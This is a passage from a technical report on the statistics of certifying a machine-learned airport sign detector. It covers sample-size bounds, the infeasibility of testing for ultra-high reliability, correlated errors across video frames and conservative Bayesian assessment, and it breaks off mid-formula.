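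$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $z = 3.29$ for a two-sided error probability of 0.001. At a miss rate near 0.1, this comes to about 6,800 images, roughly a quarter of Hoeffding's number.

Most of the difference comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it has to cover the worst case, a miss rate of one half, where the variance $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. At a rate of 0.1 the variance is 0.09, which accounts for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because the inequality overstates the probability of large deviations even in the worst case. However, the inequality is valid for every sample size and every rate, while the normal formula is approximate and requires a rough estimate of the rate beforehand.

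Both figures exceed the minimum for Pai's own requirement. With about 1,800 images, a network with a true miss rate of 0.124 would already have at most a 0.1% chance of showing a miss rate of 0.1 or less. The larger figures are mainly due to added caution, since halving the margin alone quadruples the sample.

Hoeffding's inequality is unsuitable for rare failures because it does not account for the tiny variance at such low rates. To verify the objective of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ at 95% confidence, it would require 37 million encounters without a failure, compared with 15,000 by the exact method.

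### Bounds from training data

All these bounds require test data that was not used to build the model. Training selects a network for its low error on the training data, so that error is biased downwards, and Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed model no longer applies. Pai's formula has no term for the number of models among which training chooses, so it is valid only for sizing the test set, although he suggests using it for the training set too.

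The usual remedy is to require the margin to hold for all the candidates at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of $M$ models exceeds the margin is at most $M$ times the bound for one model, so $\ln(2/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(2M/\delta)$. This increases the required sample size only modestly when $M$ is small. Developers who compare 20 finished networks on one test set and keep the best need about 36,800 images, instead of the 26,393 that Pai needs.

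Training chooses among far more models. A network with 7 million parameters of 32 bits each can take $2^{224{,}000{,}000}$ forms, for which the same formula requires about 540 billion images. Researchers have developed finer *generalisation bounds*, which use measures of a model's complexity instead of counting the possible models. If such a bound were tight, an applicant could predict the error in service from the training error, as EASA envisages in its provision on the generalisation gap.

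EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, describes a test of this on three aviation applications. Airbus Protect, the testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project. They computed four bounds for each application, first from the planned design and then from the trained network.

| Application | Parameters | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
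|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in photographs of aircraft | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
| Collision avoidance for drones | 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a guarantee that two of them differ by at most 15 adds no information. The project calls such bounds vacuous and estimates that tight bounds for the two large networks would require more than a billion training examples.

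The small network did much better because it had about 1,000 training examples for every parameter. Its developers had divided an existing table of 600 million entries among 45 networks, each meant to reproduce its own part. Even here, the bound does not directly limit the rate of wrong commands. The network gives each possible manoeuvre a score, and the drone makes the one with the lowest score. The scores can be so close that a small error changes the choice.

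The project applied its bounds to existing networks without adapting either to the other, and it approximated the large networks by simpler ones, so its results do not rule out tighter bounds for other designs. For the networks tested, though, the applicant would have to rely on held-out data, which give a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters. By the normal approximation, 6,800 independent images give the same margin for a network with 13,000 parameters as for one with 310 million, if both miss about 10% of images.

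### The limits of testing

For failures at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of $t$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and a bound at 95% confidence takes about $3/\lambda$ failure-free hours. For aviation's usual limits this gives:

| Severity | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Equivalent for one unit running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 4 months |
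| Major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Two papers from 1993 argued that no such test can establish the strictest limits for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average time to failure of $10^{10}$ hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

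A single failure would also be weak evidence of the system's reliability. Butler and Finelli show that if the testers allow a 5% risk of rejecting this system and judge by the first failure alone, they have a more than 50% chance of accepting a system that is ten times worse. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to about 1%, but would take 342 years of testing with the 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examine possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If this trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the objective, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even this estimate is valid only if the trend holds far outside the range of the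 data.

Testing faster than real time is more promising, but only for systems that rarely act. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that handles one input a day could meet the same objective after 1.3 years of testing if testing each input took a tenth of a second. A flight control system handles at least ten inputs per second, so there is no idle time to skip, and the test would take over a million years.

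The sign detector is closer to the first case. At two signs per four-hour flight, 15,000 encounters take 30,000 flight hours, yet the decisive 1.2-second sequences add up to only five hours of video. The main expense is collecting that many independent encounters.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which gives a probability for the component's future behaviour directly. For an assessor with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

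$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor should consider a failure in the next 1,000 hours as likely as not. An even chance of surviving $10^9$ hours requires $10^9$ failure-free hours first. An assessor who already has good reasons to expect a low rate can claim more, but in their example most of the final confidence must exist before the test begins.

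They also doubt that a developer's record can fill the gap. If $n$ earlier products from the same process have all met their targets, and nothing else is known about the process, the probability that the next one will meet its target is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, even assuming that the new product resembles the old ones.

The strict limits can still be reasonable goals. Littlewood and Strigini note that at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Society may need a level of safety that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

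### The same problem on the road

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. Their method, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, applies binomial statistics to miles driven without a failure. Their benchmark for human drivers is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the benchmark. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

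Driving that distance without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Demonstrating a modest improvement takes many more miles, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, they must drive more than ten billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. Kalra and Paddock give a range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what the developer wants to show about deaths and injuries. They conclude that existing fleets would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

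In Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*, Paddock says that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. She is right about deaths, because human drivers would cover that distance without one about 90% of the time. A car's record of no deaths over the same distance is therefore weak evidence that it is safer than a human driver, or even as safe. Measuring the rate of more frequent events, such as minor collisions, takes far fewer miles, but those rates are less informative about fatal crashes.

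Kalra and Paddock call for other ways of testing and for regulation that can adapt as evidence accumulates, since certainty before release may be impossible. They do not conclude that self-driving cars should stay off the road.

### Replies to the infeasibility argument

Nobody has refuted the arithmetic for black-box tests that start without prior evidence. The replies are about how widely the argument applies and what should follow from it.

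Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on credible claims about software reliability depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone is willing to pay for. A nuclear protection system with a few lines of code differs greatly from a national air traffic control network. Some readers had taken their earlier paper to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, and they reject that reading. They also complain that requirements have become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail at most once in $10^7$ demands, while a later reactor design called for $10^9$.

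Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows them may miss a chance to reduce risk. The international safety standard IEC 61508 takes an awkward middle position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

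Another response is to question the requirement. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that test results cannot push the bound low enough for avionics, but asks whether the software needs to be that reliable. Sometimes it may not, as with the braking alert, whose objective is modest enough to test because the pilot is also looking out for signs.

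There is less agreement on what to do when testing cannot provide enough evidence for a requirement that still applies. Some engineers conclude that probabilities have no place in software assurance, and others cite the infeasibility papers to defend certification by process alone. Littlewood and Strigini oppose both views, arguing that the doubt exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that a calculation showing weak grounds for confidence is useful to the people who must decide. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable have often been wrong.

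Cheap computing now lets developers run enormous numbers of simulated tests, which has weakened one practical obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini expect other doubts to take its place, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the *oracle*, the people or programs that judge each output, can be trusted. These doubts already matter at the scale of the sign detector. If the oracle misses half of all lost signs, 15,000 apparently clean encounters support a bound of $4 \times 10^{-4}$, twice the permitted rate. Running more tests with the same oracle will not reveal the mistake.

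## Whether successive errors are independent

Pai's binomial formula assumes that the network's errors on the 12 images of an encounter are independent, which he concedes they are not. The images are a tenth of a second apart, and an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots moves only 1.5 metres in that time, so the light, the angle and any obstructions barely change. If glare makes the network miss the sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the next.

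Failures of conventional software also tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022) review the explanations in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Inputs that make a program fail tend to lie close together, and real inputs change gradually, so an input that causes a failure is likely to be followed by others that do. Failures also cluster when the first one corrupts the program's internal state, or when the environment becomes steadily more demanding.

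The code around a sign detector's network may have internal state that can be corrupted, even though the network itself has none. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) describes an airborne system that adds up evidence at every tick of a fast detector. A slower model supplies part of the evidence, and the system reuses that model's last answer until the next one arrives. On one flight the slower model ran 12 times while the system added evidence 1,443 times, so the system counted each answer about 120 times. The repeated answers moved the system closer to a decision but added no new information.

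### Identically distributed but dependent

Pai still considers the images identically distributed, meaning that the network is equally likely to miss the sign in each. That does not make the misses independent. If someone tosses a coin once and writes the result down 12 times, the 12 recorded results are identically distributed, but any one of them determines the rest.

Even identical distribution is doubtful. Pai infers it from the images' common source, but the source changes during the encounter. If the first image shows the sign from 85 metres away and the twelfth from 68 metres, the sign appears about 25% larger in the twelfth and is probably easier to detect. This change is harmless. If misses are independent, with probability 0.15 in each of the first six images and 0.05 in each of the last six, the probability of losing the sign is $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, slightly lower than the $5.0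 \times 10^{-5}$ for a constant 0.1. Differences between encounters are far more harmful, because they affect all 12 images at once.

### An illustration with hard encounters

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 5.4% of encounters are hard, perhaps because of a low sun, and that the network misses the sign in each image of a hard encounter with probability 0.8. In all other encounters the probability is 0.06. Over all images, the average miss probability is

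$$0.054 \times 0.8 + 0.946 \times 0.06 \approx 0.1,$$

which satisfies Pai's limit. But 98% of hard encounters produce the seven misses that lose the sign, so

$$\Pr(\text{sign lost}) \approx 0.054 \times 0.98 \approx 0.053.$$

About 5.3% of encounters end without a confirmation. This is about 265 times the objective of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and over 1,000 times the rate the binomial formula gives for the same average.

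Adjusting the voting rule hardly helps. Lowering the confirmation threshold from 6 to 5 would make lost signs 15 times rarer if misses were independent, but in the illustration it reduces them only from 5.3% to 5.0%. A camera and network twice as fast would supply 24 images of each sign. With a threshold of 12, fewer than one sign in ten million would then be lost if misses were independent, but in the illustration the losses rise slightly, to 5.4%, because more images do not help when the network cannot recognise the sign.

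The illustration contradicts Pai's claim that requirements derived from random misses describe a tolerable worst case, at least for the limit on single images. A miss rate of 0.1 means 1.2 misses per encounter on average, and losing a sign takes at least seven, so the component can lose at most $1.2/7$, or 17%, of signs. This worst case occurs when some encounters have exactly seven misses and the rest have none. If no encounter has more than six misses, the component never loses a sign. Guaranteeing the objective for every possible pattern of misses would require a per-image limit of $\tfrac{7}{12} \times 2 \times 10^{-4}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, which is over 800 times stricter than 0.1.

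The component in the illustration would soon fail the tests on real, correlated sequences that Pai requires, because its chance of getting through even 100 encounters without losing a sign is 0.4%. The per-image limit is therefore only a design target for the network's developers, and the evidence for safety must come from the test on encounters.

A more refined formula could partly restore the link between images and encounters. *The missing link* (2021), a template for safety cases in automated driving by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, requires a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence of errors in terms of single-frame errors. The expression may differ between sets of conditions. In the illustration, engineers could apply the binomial formula separately to hard and easy encounters and take the weighted average to get the correct 5.3%. They would need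 to know which encounters are hard, and misses would have to be independent within each group.

### How much information correlated images carry

The safest course is to treat the whole encounter as the demand and record only whether the component confirmed the sign. The way misses cluster within an encounter then does not matter. Correlation between images changes the precision of a miss rate measured on images, but it does not change the braking alert's figure of 15,000 encounters without a lost sign, which is already based on whole encounters.

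Let $r$ be the correlation between misses in two images of the same encounter. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the network always misses either all the images or none. When encounters differ only in their miss probability $q$, as in the illustration,

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.054 \times 0.946 \times (0.8-0.06)^2}{0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31,$$

where $p$ is the average of $q$. For $n$ images in groups of $m$, the effective sample size is

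$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

The denominator is called the *design effect*. With $m = 12$ and $r = 0.31$ it is about 4.4, so Pai's 26,393 images are equivalent to about 5,970 independent ones. The full set comes from roughly 2,200 encounters, so each encounter is equivalent to 2.7 independent images.

Filming each encounter for longer or at a higher frame rate adds only limited information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of preference ratings, derives from the same variance formula that a single group can never count as more than $1/r$ independent observations. In the illustration, that limit is 3.2 independent images per encounter, however many the camera takes.

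Groups of unequal size complicate the calculation of effective sample size, because large groups contribute more pairs of correlated observations. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analyses 25,028 scored partial solutions to 500 questions, in groups of 8 to 135 per question. The average group has 50 members, but the average solution belongs to a group of 61. The direct calculation gives an effective sample size of 812, while an estimate from the spread of simulated results gives about 1,300. Applicants should therefore state how they computed the effective sample size.

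*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that the design effect describes only the variance of an average, so putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into a binomial formula is a rough approximation. Replacing 26,393 with an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 5,970 in Hoeffding's inequality raises the bound on the probability of a misleading test from 0.1% to 36%. A guarantee that holds for any pattern of correlation within encounters has to use one value per encounter, such as the share of images missed, and needs 26,393 encounters, or about 317,000 images. The first calculation is a heuristic and the second is very cautious, since neither uses the actual variance. In the illustration, the miss rate measured on the original 26,393 images would still be within 0.012 of the true rate about 99.8% of the time.

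The voting rule can also fail when the correlation is low. If only one encounter in 1,000 in the illustration is hard, the average miss rate drops to 0.061 and $r$ to about 0.01, which reduces the effective sample size by only a tenth. But the component still loses one sign in 1,000, five times as many as the objective allows, while the binomial formula predicts two in a million. The correlation is low because it is an average over all encounters, and the lost signs come from the few hard ones.

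### Two models of clustered errors

The *beta-binomial* model gives each encounter its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and treats misses within the encounter as independent given that probability. If the distribution has parameters $a$ and $b$, the average miss probability is $a/(a+b)$ and the correlation between misses in the same encounter is $1/(a+b+1)$, so engineers can fit both to test data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends this model over the effective sample size.

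A *Markov chain* describes misses that persist for a while and then end. In the version that Salako and Zhao use, $x$ is the overall failure probability and $\lambda$ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The correlation between neighbouring outcomes is

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda - x}{1-x},$$

and it shrinks to $\rho^k$ for outcomes $k$ steps apart. If $\lambda = x$, the outcomes are independent. The average run of failures lasts $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps.

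The table compares these models with the earlier patterns. The average miss rate is 0.1 in every case, and a sign needs 6 detections out of 12.

| Pattern of misses | Average correlation within an encounter | Signs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.005% |
| Markov chain with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.12 | 1.1% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.31 | 4.6% |
| Hard and easy encounters | 0.31 | 5.3% |
| All 12 images or none | 1 | 10% |
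| Exactly 7 images or none | 0.50 | 17% |

Even under the Markov chain, where runs of misses last only two images on average, the number of lost signs is more than 50 times what the objective allows. The beta-binomial gives results close to those of the illustration it approximates, but it can be badly wrong when hard encounters are rare. When fitted to the version with one hard encounter in 1,000, it predicts 1.5 lost signs per 100,000, about 1/65 of the correct number. This is because a smooth curve fitted to the average and the correlation assigns almost no probability to a small, separate group of very hard encounters.

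Markov chains suit systems in which the length of a gap in detection matters. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1, the probability of missing the vehicle in a given run of 14 images would be $10^{-14}$. For the Markov chain in the table, it is about one in 82,000. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses such chains to insert gaps into a driving simulation. It separately sets how often the car fails to see an object and how long the gaps last on average, up to ten seconds. A ten-second gap would be longer than the sign detector's entire 1.2-second sequence.

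### Evidence from recent perception systems

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show that errors cluster in video and other sensor recordings, though few report the correlation itself. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding rip currents in beach videos, treats its 71 test videos as the effective sample because models "tend to succeed or fail on whole videos". In one 150-frame clip of a current carrying a plume of sediment, 14 of the 20 models that only had to detect whether a current was present were right on every frame. Of 16 detector configurations from two model families that also had to locate the current, six never located it correctly.

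The results in *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) can be used to estimate how much correlation between errors reduces the effective sample size. The paper tests whether models can pick out the true continuation of a household video from 11 candidates, using 27,000 trials from 704 videos. For the best model, allowing for correlation within videos widens the margin of error from 0.0053 to 0.0112. This multiplies the variance by about 4.5, so the trials are equivalent to roughly 6,000 independent ones. The same trials are equivalent to about 15,000 for a second model and 22,000 for a third. The correlation therefore depends on the model as well as the recordings, so a manufacturer cannot use a value of $r$ measured on another network.

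*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) provides less direct evidence. It describes a monitor that warns when a car's laser-based detector has missed a road user. The monitor predicts misses 0.5 to 1.5 seconds ahead about as well as it recognises them in the current frame, which Yatbaz and colleagues think may be partly because errors persist. The paper's data also allow a rough test of independence. The detector missed a road user in 13.5% of frames from the 560 driving scenes used to train the monitor, and in 16.4% of frames from the 140 scenes used to tune it. If frames were independent and the scenes were divided at random, this gap would be more than five standard errors. With about 40 frames per scene, a correlation of 0.2 between frames in the same scene would make the gap unremarkable.

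*Following the Flow* (2026) also provides evidence that successive misses are not independent. It measures the longest unbroken series of misses for each small moving target. The existing detectors it examines respond in bursts, with short stretches of frequent detections between longer stretches of few.

Clustering does not always matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examines preference ratings of which few share a prompt, so allowing for correlation within prompts barely changes the standard errors. Clustering usually matters much more in video, where many frames come from the same clip.

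Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show that a safety claim can depend on whether frames or whole recordings are treated as independent. They tested whether a laser-based car detector kept its share of wrong detections below a limit when conditions changed, for example from clear weather to rain. They reached a definite answer in 168 of 240 cases when they treated frames as independent, but in only 5 of the 240 when they treated whole recordings as independent. To select a detector setting for a limit of 1%, they would have needed at least 299 recordings without a wrong detection, but the validation set of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, has 150.

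Patel and Jung consider only the count by recordings valid unless someone shows that frames are independent. Counting by recordings discards any new information in a recording's later frames. Patel and Jung leave estimating the actual dependence to future work.

### Resampling whole encounters

Testers can allow for clustering without choosing a model of it. The *cluster bootstrap* draws encounters at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. It keeps all the images from each chosen encounter and recalculates the miss rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. *Prediction or Persistence?* resamples its 704 videos 10,000 times, and *RipBench* resamples its 71 videos 1,000 times.

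The bootstrap can only reproduce variation that is present in the test set. In the illustration, a test of 30 encounters has a 19% chance of including no hard ones, and the bootstrap would then give a narrow interval around 0.06. The bootstrap also fails for rare events. If the component loses no signs in the test, it loses none in any resample, and the upper bound is zero. For lost signs, testers should use the exact binomial bound with encounters as the units.

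That bound requires the encounters to be independent, which depends on how the testers collect them. If they draw each encounter at random from all the fleet's taxiing, the outcomes are independent, even though two encounters on the same foggy morning have much in common. The outcomes are not independent if a test campaign spends a month at each of ten airports, because the same faded sign may appear hundreds of times and all the encounters of one day share its weather. Patel and Jung raise this problem for nuScenes, where several scenes may come from one continuous drive with the same car, day and weather.

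Suppose the campaign records 1,500 encounters at each of the ten airports, 15,000 in all, and loses no sign. If each airport's signs were either always or never detectable, the campaign would amount to ten observations, and the 95% bound on the loss rate would be 26%. Much weaker dependence matters too. With a loss rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and a correlation of only 0.001 between encounters at the same airport, if one encounter ends in a loss, any other there is six times as likely to do so. The design effect is then 2.5, and the 15,000 encounters are equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones.

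*Prediction or Persistence?* finds the right unit in a practical way, at least for errors common enough to measure, by repeating the bootstrap with larger and larger groups. For the best model, the margin of error is 0.0053 for single trials, 0.0078 for stretches of continuous activity, 0.0112 for videos and 0.0119 for the people filmed. The last step adds little, so grouping by video captures nearly all the dependence. Testers of a sign detector could do the same with images, encounters, flights, days and airports. They would need many airports for the last step, because three or four are too few to represent airports in general.

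The choice of unit also affects how developers divide their data. If they assign single frames at random, almost identical images end up in both the training set and the test set, and the test no longer measures how the network handles new signs. Developers should assign each encounter, and preferably each airport, entirely to one set.

### Checking the assumption

A first check is to look at errors in the order they occurred. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does this by plotting the part of each error not explained by its model against the order of the experiments. Drifts or clusters in the plot suggest that successive errors are not independent.

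*Autocorrelation* measures the pattern as the correlation between each image's outcome and the outcome $k$ images later. *Revisiting Ground-Truth Synthesis from High-Speed Video* (2026) applies it to repeated frames in high-speed video, which are yes-or-no events like misses. It estimates what chance alone would produce by shuffling the order of the events within each clip 2,000 times. All 19 affected clips show significant autocorrelation. The average is 0.24 between neighbouring positions, 0.20 at a distance of two and 0.42 at a distance of three, so checking only neighbours would have understated the clustering.

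A *runs test* counts runs, which are unbroken sequences of the same outcome. Four misses and eight detections in random order form 6.3 runs on average. If the four misses are consecutive and fall in the middle, there are three runs. Random ordering produces three or fewer 2.4% of the time. Testers can combine such results over many encounters.

Neither check, when applied within encounters, would detect the problem in the illustration. There the misses of a hard encounter come in random order, and there are simply too many of them. Shuffling its images changes nothing. Testers therefore also have to compare the number of misses per encounter with the binomial distribution. For 2,200 encounters the expected numbers are:

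| Misses among 12 images | Encounters if misses are independent | Encounters in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 621 | 990 |
| 1 to 3 | 1,522 | 1,082 |
| 4 to 6 | 56 | 11 |
| 7 or more | 0.1 | 116 |

The departure from the binomial distribution is obvious here, but if only one encounter in 1,000 is hard, the same test contains about two hard encounters on average and has an 11% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the counts fit the binomial distribution and the testers have no reason to doubt it. When hard encounters occur, they may barely affect a statistic that summarises the whole table, so testers should individually examine every encounter with many misses. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.06, even one encounter with ten misses would be practically impossible.

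Checking whether lost signs cluster from one encounter to the next is even harder, because a component that meets its objective loses few signs. Suppose each loss raises the probability of losing the next sign from 0.0002 to 0.2, a thousandfold increase. Four out of five losses are still followed by a success, so a test with three losses has about an even chance of showing no two consecutive losses.

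If no sign is lost, there is nothing to correlate. In the Markov model, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is

$$(1-x)\left[1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right]^{n-1}.$$

For small $x$, this makes the number of failure-free encounters needed for 95% confidence about $3/\big((1-\lambda)x\big)$. The usual 15,000 become 30,000 if half of all losses are followed by another, and 150,000 if nine in ten are. At $\lambda = 1$, the probability of seeing no failures is $1-x$ for a test of any length. Salako and Zhao point out that a long run without failures then cannot distinguish a faultless system from one whose outcomes are perfectly correlated and whose first outcome happened to be a success. Their conservative Bayesian method includes this doubt in the assessment from the start.

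A statistical test may fail to reject independence because it had too little data. An applicant who relies on independence therefore needs to justify it by how the safety test was run, for example by showing that each encounter was drawn separately and at random from the fleet's operations.

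## Conservative Bayesian assessment when independence is in doubt

An assessor who has checked how the testers chose their encounters may be nearly certain that the outcomes are independent. A classical confidence bound cannot account for the remaining doubt, because its calculation either assumes independence or does not. Bayesian inference can include this doubt, because it assigns probabilities to everything the assessor does not know, including the failure probability itself.

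### Updating a belief about a failure probability

Let $X$ be the component's unknown probability of failure per demand. Before the test, the assessor chooses a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of $X$ is. The assessor then uses the test results to update the prior to a *posterior*. A common prior is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$ and whose mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If the component fails $k$ of $n$ independent demands, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha+k$ and $\beta+n-k$.

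The braking alert may lose at most one sign in 5,000. A prior with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5{,}000$ has a mean almost exactly equal to this limit and gives a 63% probability that the alert meets its objective. After 10,000 encounters without a lost sign, the parameters become 1 and 15,000, and the probability rises to 95%. With one lost sign among the 10,000, it would be 80%.

These are probabilities that this particular alert meets its objective, which a classical bound does not provide. The test also needs a third fewer encounters than the classical 15,000, because the prior is equivalent to about 5,000 unobserved clean encounters.

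The choice of prior matters a great deal. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares three prior shapes for a nuclear protection system. The table uses these shapes, scaled to the alert's objective, and all three have the same mean.

| Prior parameters | Initial probability of meeting the objective | Clean encounters needed for 95% |
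|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10,000 | 59% | 13,700 |
| 1 and 5,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 0.1 and 500 | 83% | 2,400 |

The length of the test varies by a factor of almost six across the rows, and few assessors could say which row describes their beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a complete prior adds assumptions for which the assessor has no evidence. The data would outweigh those assumptions if a test produced many failures, but tests of safety-critical components produce few or none, so the assumptions influence the conclusion.

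### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which dates from 2011, the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below this target". Infinitely many priors satisfy such a statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues use two beliefs. The assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and is certain that it is no lower than $p_l$, the best that current technology allows. The claim to support is that $X$ is at most $b$, a less demanding bound than the goal. The optimisation problem is

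$$\text{minimise } \Pr(X \le b \mid k \text{ failures in } n \text{ demands}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(X \le \varepsilon) = \theta,\;\; \Pr(X \ge p_l) = 1.$$

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior places all its probability on just two values. When the test produces no failures, they are easy to find. Among the values that meet the goal, $\varepsilon$ itself is the least likely to survive the test, so the whole of $\theta$ goes there. Among the unacceptable values, the one just above $b$ is the most likely to survive, so it gets the remaining $1-\theta$. Any probability between $\varepsilon$ and $b$ would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. The resulting confidence is

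$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's question of how far self-driving cars must travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The classical answer was 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles to reach 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

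The same formula applies to the braking alert. Suppose the engineering goal is one lost sign in 50,000, ten times better than the objective. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, 4,150 clean encounters are enough for 95% confidence in the objective. With 50% prior confidence, 16,400 are needed, and with 10%, 28,600. No number of encounters can support a bound stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below the goal the failure probability might be.

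If one failure occurs during the test, the worst prior moves $\theta$ from $\varepsilon$ down to $p_l$, because a component that almost never fails is unlikely to produce one. If the best achievable rate for the alert is one loss in a million, an assessor with 90% prior confidence then needs about 30,400 encounters, including the one that ends in a loss. If the rate is one in a billion, the assessor needs about 65,000. The assessor's belief about this rate made no difference to the failure-free test, but here it roughly doubles the number of encounters needed.

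The worst prior also depends on the question. For example, the prior that minimises confidence in a bound differs from the one that maximises the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one question to answer the other gives results that are too optimistic.

### Two papers without the independence assumption

Salako and Zhao's two 2022 papers use the Markov chain from the previous section, known in this literature as the Klotz model. Its parameters are the overall failure probability $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another failure. Successes and failures cluster if $\lambda > x$ (positive dependence) and tend to alternate if $\lambda < x$ (negative dependence). The assessor knows neither parameter, so the prior is over pairs $(x, \lambda)$. The assessor also states a confidence $\phi_1$ that the dependence is negative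 and a confidence $\phi_2$ that it is positive, which leaves $1-\phi_1-\phi_2$ as the confidence in independence.

The *Unnecessity* paper still requires a complete prior for $x$, but no beliefs about how $x$ and $\lambda$ are related, and it covers only tests without failures. Salako and Zhao use a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, their three beta priors, and 5% confidence in each kind of dependence. At first, the conservative result is close to the one that assumes independence. As demands without failures accumulate, the result under independence approaches certainty, while the conservative one reaches a maximum and then falls towards zero. The two results stay close longest for the prior with the most initial confidence in the target.

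In their other paper, on possibly correlated tests, Salako and Zhao replace the complete prior with the two limited beliefs, about the engineering goal and the best achievable rate. They also allow failures during the test. This version is more practical for learned components, which usually fail some tests.

Their solution for a clean test adds one term to the earlier formula. Negative dependence has almost no effect on the result, so it is left out here. Writing $\phi$ for the confidence in positive dependence, and assuming that it is no larger than $1-\theta$, the worst-case confidence is

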